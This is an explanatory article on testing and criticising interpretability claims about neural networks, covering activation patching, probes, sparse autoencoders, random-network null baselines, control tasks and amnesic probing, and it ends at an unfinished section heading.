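# Red-teaming interpretability research: how claims about model internals are tested and criticised

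## What an interpretability claim says and how one is tested

Red-teaming interpretability research means deliberately trying to find flaws in published claims about the inner workings of neural networks. A network such as a language model gets its abilities from training, an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs improve. Nobody writes down how the trained network arrives at an answer, so interpretability researchers try to find out. An interpretability claim is a statement about what a trained network represents or computes internally, as opposed to what it outputs. Examples are "these components work out which name comes next" and "this pattern of activity stands for honesty". Good evidence for such claims is hard to get, and researchers have often settled for less. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote of their own field in *Open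 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace".

### Inside a transformer

Most of the disputed claims concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers often study, each vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to the vector at each token position. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

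A layer has two parts, attention heads followed by neurons. The attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, move information between positions. For each position, a head weights that position and the earlier ones according to how well their vectors match, then copies in a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. If x is the residual stream entering the attention part, and h₁(x) to h₁₂(x) are the outputs of the heads, the stream leaving it is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's term and leave the others in place. The neurons work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

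After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. The intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations.

### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations, without changing the network. To look for sentiment, a researcher might record the activations at one layer on a few thousand labelled reviews, train the probe on some of the reviews and check its accuracy on the rest. The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in the space of activations.

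In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution and observes how the output changes. The crudest version sets the contribution to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average activation as a baseline. They instead replaced the contribution with its average over a reference set of sentences, which removes what varies between sentences and keeps what is constant.

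Individual neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the list's entries, and the penalty keeps most entries at zero. Each entry is a feature with its own direction, and researchers usually name it by reading the texts on which it is active. The rebuilding is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder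 with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

### Activation patching on one example

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. The standard example is indirect object identification, the task that Wang and colleagues studied. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, explains that it is appealing because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and because the experimenter can freely vary names, places and sentence patterns.

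The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The score compares only the two names, though, and the right name's average probability among all words was only 49%.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. In the clean run the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses a sentence with one crucial change: the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". The patched run repeats the corrupted sentence, except that one attention head's output comes from the clean run. With invented numbers:

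| Run | Sentence ends | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "John gave a drink to" | 16.0 | 12.5 | +3.5 |
| Corrupted | "Mary gave a drink to" | 12.5 | 16.0 | −3.5 |
| Patched | "Mary gave a drink to", one head's output from the clean run | 13.6 | 15.0 | −1.4 |

The patching effect is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), which here is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.30. A head with no part in the task would score near 0, and a patch that fully restored the clean behaviour would score 1. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 144 patched runs for each pair of sentences.

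The 0.30 means that the head's clean output was enough to recover some of the behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model needs that head. To test that, researchers patch the other way, putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run. The logit difference might then fall only from +3.5 to +2.8, a loss of a tenth of the gap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two results can disagree when either of two heads can supply the answer. Restoring one of them helps a good deal, while breaking one does little because the other still works. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that when they knocked out the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, backup heads took over.

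The choice of corrupted sentence also matters, because a patch can only trace what differs between the two sentences. Swapping the repeated name traces how the model distinguishes the giver from the recipient, but not how it predicts that a name should come next, since both sentences call for one. A sweep over single heads can also miss relevant heads. With this same corruption and score, Zhang and Nanda flagged only one of the three main name mover heads.

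### Six kinds of claim

From results like these, researchers draw conclusions of at least six kinds.

| Kind of claim | An example for the name task | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be read out | "The repeated name is decodable at layer 7" | A probe that works on new sentences and beats a suitable control |
| A component causes a behaviour | "This head affects the choice of name" | An ablation or patch that changes the output on stated prompts |
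| A circuit, meaning a set of components and their connections, is the mechanism | "These 26 heads are how the model does it" | The set does the task with the rest knocked out, and rival sets can be ruled out |
| A unit means a concept | "This feature stands for repeated names" | Activity on the concept and not elsewhere, over varied text, and a matching effect when someone changes it |
| A finding holds on other inputs and models | "Language models solve the task this way" | Repetition with other sentences, training runs and models |
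| An explanation is useful for a task | "Knowing the circuit lets us fix mistakes" | A gain over simpler methods at that task |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the gaps between such claims with a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, the next holds the effects of interventions, and the top one holds counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. For example, a probe that predicts a model's refusal of harmful requests from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there. But the probe would also succeed if an earlier layer encoded a different concept that drove both the activations and the refusal. If editing the activations changes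 refusals, then they do affect refusal on the prompts tested. Other routes through the network might produce the same effect, though, so a successful edit is not enough to justify calling what was edited "the refusal mechanism".

Claims about what a neuron represents are hard to test when two concepts always occur together in the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a translation model must choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron determines the choice. Sentences like those in the training data can't show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", and so can't show whether the model is choosing a gender by profession. Testing this requires inputs where only one of the concepts is present, such as sentences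 about female doctors or about men who aren't doctors.

The gaps also show up in measurements on real models. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Probes could read the kind of question from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's clean activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. By the usual standards, the leading head appears to store "add" or "subtract", but a transfer test did not support this. Moving its activation from an addition question into a matching subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while a control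 patch from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The patch had therefore carried over general context rather than a particular operation. The full version of this test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and question type, and Quirke does not rule out a portable "add" state in untested components.

### A sentence that slides

In October 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark posted the first version of *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They had trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and dates from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models as these processed the names of places and events. The abstract stated that "modern LLMs acquire structured knowledge about fundamental dimensions such as space and time", and took this as support for the view that the models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".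 That sentence moves from something close to the probing result to a claim about the kind of thing the network contains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, largely accepted the results but rejected the inference: "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Gurnee and Tegmark also had evidence from intervening on individual neurons, though only with what they called basic interventions. In the conference version, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) weakened the claim, writing that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

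Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade 186 claims from 50 papers by the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. In 53.5% of them, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the method supported. That figure is uncertain, because when seven models graded the same claims with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Much also depends on how verbs such as "encodes" are classified. The grading instructions put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts it on the bottom one. They warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. The warning is fair, because a sound experiment can be loosely described, but loose wording still leaves readers unsure what the experiment established.

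### What a critic can attack

Red-teaming research means attacking a published claim or method by rerunning it, testing it on a case where it should fail, or building a rival explanation that fits the same data. In AI safety, red-teaming usually means attacking a model, for instance by searching for prompts that make it misbehave. Replication overlaps with red-teaming research but has a more neutral aim, since someone who repeats a study with new code or models may be happy to see the result hold.

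Critics may dispute a method, a conclusion or the value of the whole interpretability programme, and a successful criticism of one need not undermine the others. Zhang and Nanda criticised a method, showing that two common ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise and swapping in another word, led to different sets of important heads on the name task. They concluded that earlier results obtained with noise might depend on that choice, not that they were false. Marcus disputed a conclusion but did not challenge the probes. Critics of the whole programme could be right even if every published finding were true. The best-known example of such criticism is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, which disputes the ways in which interpretability is supposed to make AI safer. Charbel-Raphaël,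 who wrote the post, later conceded that some of its claims had become incorrect, partly because of sparse autoencoders, but held that "red-teaming a big, established research agenda remains crucial". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a paper for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, defends the programme. Methods and conclusions are easier to test than the programme's value, which depends partly on values and forecasts that no experiment on a network's internals can settle.

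### How the practice grew

Early tests and criticism focused on explanations of image classifiers. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on, and found some that did not depend on the classifier. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos criticised much of the field for building intuitions instead of stating hypotheses that a test could refute. A year later Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people read very different meanings into the same direction in the language model BERT, depending on which collection of texts the example sentences came from. Much of the work that followed appeared on forums, where Chan and colleagues posted causal scrubbing in 2022. This method tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a series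 of critical posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He discussed it on the podcast AXRP that year, along with the more practical test of whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden triggers deliberately planted in a network.

From 2023 on, critics increasingly ran experiments on the field's most popular tools. Many of these critics used the tools themselves, including Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both of the guides to patching cited above. By early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues could list several interpretations that had failed later checks, and cases where different teams had explained the same phenomenon differently. The audits of 2026 each covered many papers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten prominent papers for a section setting out the assumptions behind their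 causal claims and found none. Two coders then found none in a sample of thirty, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The audits need checking too, since Lin and Liu describe the indirect object study as patching 10 attention heads, whereas Wang and colleagues tested every head in the model and reported a circuit of 26.

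## Running the method on a network with nothing to find

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a null baseline, a comparison case that lacks the structure the method is meant to detect. One example is a network with random weights instead of learned ones. If the method reports the structure there too, its results on trained networks are in doubt.

### The dead salmon

The best-known example comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain. Sixteen voxels showed a significant response at p <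 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance alone. A threshold of 0.001 lets through about one noise voxel in a thousand, or about eight out of 8,064. The salmon produced twice that, but false hits come in clumps because noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels, partly due to the software smoothing the image. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but 67 of 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not used one, according to Bennett and colleagues' journal article of the same title.

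The same arithmetic applies to a search through the features of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with sarcasm, and none of them has one. At p < 0.001, about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 features will pass anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is more than 99.99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a feature must reach p < 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false hits among the features reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/10,000, and keeps the first k features. If 30 features pass, the largest of their p-values is at most 0.00015.

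Corrections make thresholds stricter, which also hides real effects. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that neuroscientists too often interpret a result below the threshold as no effect.

### The argument, premise by premise

The salmon study is a simple case of a more general argument:

1. On a trained network, the method gives some result, for instance a high score for how well its features can be explained.
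2. The null case lacks the structure that the result is supposed to reveal.
3. On the null case, the method gives an equally good result.
4. A result is evidence for a structure only if it is more likely when the structure is present than when it is absent.
5. So the result on the trained network is not evidence for the structure.

Bayes' rule makes the fourth premise precise. The odds that the structure exists, given the result, equal the prior odds multiplied by P(result | structure) / P(result | no structure). The numerator can't exceed 1, so a method that gives the result in 90% of null cases can raise the odds by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A method that gives the result in 0.1% of null cases could raise them by a factor of up to 1,000.

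The conclusion is only about the evidence. The trained network may well have the structure, and a better method might show it. Defenders of the method tend to dispute either the second premise, arguing that the null case contains more than the critic supposes, or the third, arguing that the two results look equal only on a crude measure.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps highlight each pixel according to its gradient, which is how much the classifier's score for the chosen class changes when that pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner-looking maps by discarding negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether maps like these depend on the classifier at all.

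Their parameter-randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random ones, step by step from the output back towards the input. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A map that reflects what the network learned should change along the way. Their label-randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with the labels shuffled. That network memorised its training set well enough to get more than 95% of it right, but it can only guess on new images. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look different for the two networks.

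Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were random, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were made random, but the signs of the pixel scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately. These two methods multiply the gradient by the image, or do something close to it, so features of the image remain visible whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, an image filter that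 involves no model.

Later work questioned the tests themselves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights. It also measured infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input. Infidelity rose sharply from the second or third randomised layer on, but this depended on the randomisation method.

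Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network and a trained one may therefore both respond mainly to the digit, in which case the correct maps for the two would look alike. The similarity would then come from the task rather than from a fault in the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, might have the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the image alone doesn't reveal the answer. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a certain group determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the object that determined the label.

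Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the model. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods, because guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass it. Their evidence is example maps compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, although Yona and Greenfeld did know which object the map should pick out. On ordinary photographs, if guided backpropagation produces the same map for a trained classifier and an untrained one, a person looking for a bug in the trained classifier still learns nothing from the map, even if it is correct.

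### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to language models. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
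- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as in the original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector.

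Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read texts on which the feature was active and wrote an explanation. It then saw texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks matched the feature's activity. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near guessing. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

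Much of the overlap comes from the kind of features found. In an untrained model, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or the documents to carry in a camper van. The explanation correctly said that the feature responded to that word. An explanation of such a simple feature can easily score well, and the method can find the feature even if the network has learned nothing.

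Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over tokens, where p is the share of the activity that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had features that were both widely spread and well explained. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control also had high entropy.

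A defender can therefore dispute the third premise here, because the results matched on average score but not on a measure closer to what people want from features. Heap and colleagues agree, and say they do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned. They first posted the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its current title identifies the metrics as the problem. Their result is still a problem for any study that offers a high average explanation score as its main evidence for learned features.

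### Random dictionaries on a trained model

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. In one baseline they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the directions and the activation thresholds. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting point at 0.8 or more. They tested these baselines on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using autoencoders with up to 131,072 features.

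They reported that the baselines matched fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders; 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature; and 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test. The editing test swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language it says Parisians speak.

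The word "matched" fits the soft-frozen version much better than the others. For JumpReLU, a common type of autoencoder, the reconstruction captured 0.85 of the variance in the activations after full training, 0.79 with soft-frozen directions, 0.60 with a fixed encoder and 0.58 with fixed directions. On the editing test, fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. But the soft-frozen version is a doubtful null, because its directions can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one, and the encoder trains without restriction.

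The concept-prediction result is harder to explain away. With the directions entirely fixed, the best single feature predicted concepts with an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity setting. The trained autoencoder scored the same, and guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that such scores can arise because, among tens of thousands of features, some will align with a concept by chance. This is the multiple-comparisons problem again, since the score comes from the best feature found in a very large search.

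Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common, so autoencoders can sometimes find the true directions. The 71% is also well below the 85% that a trained autoencoder reached on Gemma's activations, so the experiment does not show that the best reconstructions are equally uninformative. The researchers describe their work as criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders.

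### Explanations as statistical estimates

By late 2025 critics had reported that saliency maps, autoencoders, probes, circuit searches and causal abstraction (matching a network to a high-level algorithm) had all produced explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, proposed one remedy for all these methods. They use "dead salmon" only for cases where a full analysis pipeline returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In their own example, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

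Their proposal treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, estimated from limited data. A researcher first states three things: a distribution μ of questions to ask about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and D the difference between the two output distributions. The quality of an explanation e is then its expected error,

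L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ.

Since nobody can ask every question on every input, the explanation a researcher finds is an estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty, such as how much it varies across datasets and random seeds. It should also beat a stated alternative. For the latter, Méloux and colleagues run the same method on B randomised networks and compute

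p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks equal the trained network's score, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so a basic version of the test takes little compute.

The test needs more random networks when a researcher makes many claims. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires p values of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks, and testing 10,000 features separately would take 199,999. A standard solution is to compare the best feature in the trained network with the best feature in each random one. The researcher then searches every random network as widely as the trained one, and 20 random networks are again enough.

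Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task repeated one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on place names, using a small Pythia model. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. With random layers on top, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. With the trained layers it rose slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers. Training the layers therefore added some geographic information, but much of what a probe finds in them was already in the token embeddings.

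The film-review result warrants the caution that Taylor and colleagues urge on neuroscientists. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real.

### What a fair null holds fixed

Random networks do well on these tests because they still give each word its own vector, and their random layers scramble that vector without destroying it. Heap and colleagues show this with a toy model. If an input x is a mixture Dz of a few active concepts z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a mixture of the same concepts along different directions. An autoencoder that finds those concepts has found real structure in the input. In the same way, the average of a review's random word vectors still reflects whether the review contains "terrible". Adebayo and colleagues similarly conceded in 2018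 that untrained image networks have useful representations because of their architecture.

Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on the claim. "This feature is active on the word 'papers'" can be true of an untrained network, so a random network can't serve as a null for it. A random network can serve as a null for "Training taught the model this feature", because that claim is false of an untrained network by definition. Each null keeps some properties and removes others, so different nulls test different claims.

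| Null | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh random vector for every token | Trained weights | Any stable link between a word and its vector | Does the method find patterns in noise? |
| All weights random | Architecture and text | Everything learned | Did training contribute? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about single words | What the layers learned | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
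| Training on shuffled labels | Images and training procedure | The link between image and label | Does the explanation depend on what the labels mean? |
| Random autoencoder directions | The trained model's activations | Learned feature directions | Did it help to learn the directions? |

A null that keeps too little is easy to beat. Every layer of the trained BERT beats random guessing on film reviews, but guessing uses neither the words nor anything the network computed from them, so this doesn't show that the computation helped. A null can also hide a real finding by keeping too much. Embeddings are learned in training, so a researcher who holds the trained embeddings fixed and finds no further gain can't conclude that the model learned nothing about geography.

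The comparison is most informative when the input doesn't already contain the answer in a simple form. Yona and Greenfeld built their image pairs to meet this condition, and Méloux and colleagues recommend language tasks in which a linear probe can't recover the target from the tokens. Board games may offer another case. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its rare elements, such as uncommon words, tend to correspond to concepts. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from any single symbol in the record of a game.

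## Information that can be read out and information the model uses

Even when a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, the network may not use the information the probe finds. A property is decodable from a layer if a given kind of probe can predict it from the layer's activations on new inputs. The network uses the property if its later computation depends on that information, so that changing the information would change the output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the difference with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts prices accurately by reversing whatever the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe these predictions or trade on them.

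### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task itself. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to name each word's part of speech. If the activations identify the word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, and a high score shows little more than that the activations identify words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, drawing common tags more often, and kept the label the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

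selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested linear probes and multilayer probes (small neural networks with hidden units between input and output) on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
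| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, switches off random units during training, but it did not help. Using a smaller probe helped and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels.

Selectivity can also distinguish layers on which probes are about equally accurate. Linear probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors, but their selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. This suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

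Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes ran on a random model. Low selectivity may therefore be partly due to the activations, not just to an overpowered probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that is hard to learn scores worse even if it ends up accurate.

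Researchers still use control tasks, and the best ones test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state will succeed or fail in recovering an answer. Such a probe could do well just by identifying the state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, which rules out the positional shortcut. However, selectivity of any kind only measures what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

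### Information the model had no reason to keep

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model tell the answers apart. A probe of this model still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

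Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A weakness of the experiment is that a model trained only on the past tense doesn't need information about tense, but is also never exposed to the variation in tense that it might learn to ignore.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The models judged whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c varied throughout training and had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse when the model had fewer hidden units, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep irrelevant information.

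### Removing a property

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property, then removed the part of each activation h that the probe used by applying a projection P for which WPh = 0. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the stripped activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

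Removing any directions can do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. With its activations intact, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, a high figure because its input included the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
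| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, but removing it did not lower BERT's accuracy. Part of speech mattered a great deal. Elazar and colleagues also list grammatical relations, such as subject and object, as important, because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. But removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 82 points. Both removals took out 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries, which left little information of any kind.

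The results changed somewhat when BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training. Removing grammatical relations reduced accuracy from about 57% to 4.7%, but so did removing random directions, so this result gives no evidence that BERT uses these relations in particular. Removing phrase starts now lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use them slightly. The main experiments also tested only the last step of the computation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

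### Searching for what a model knows

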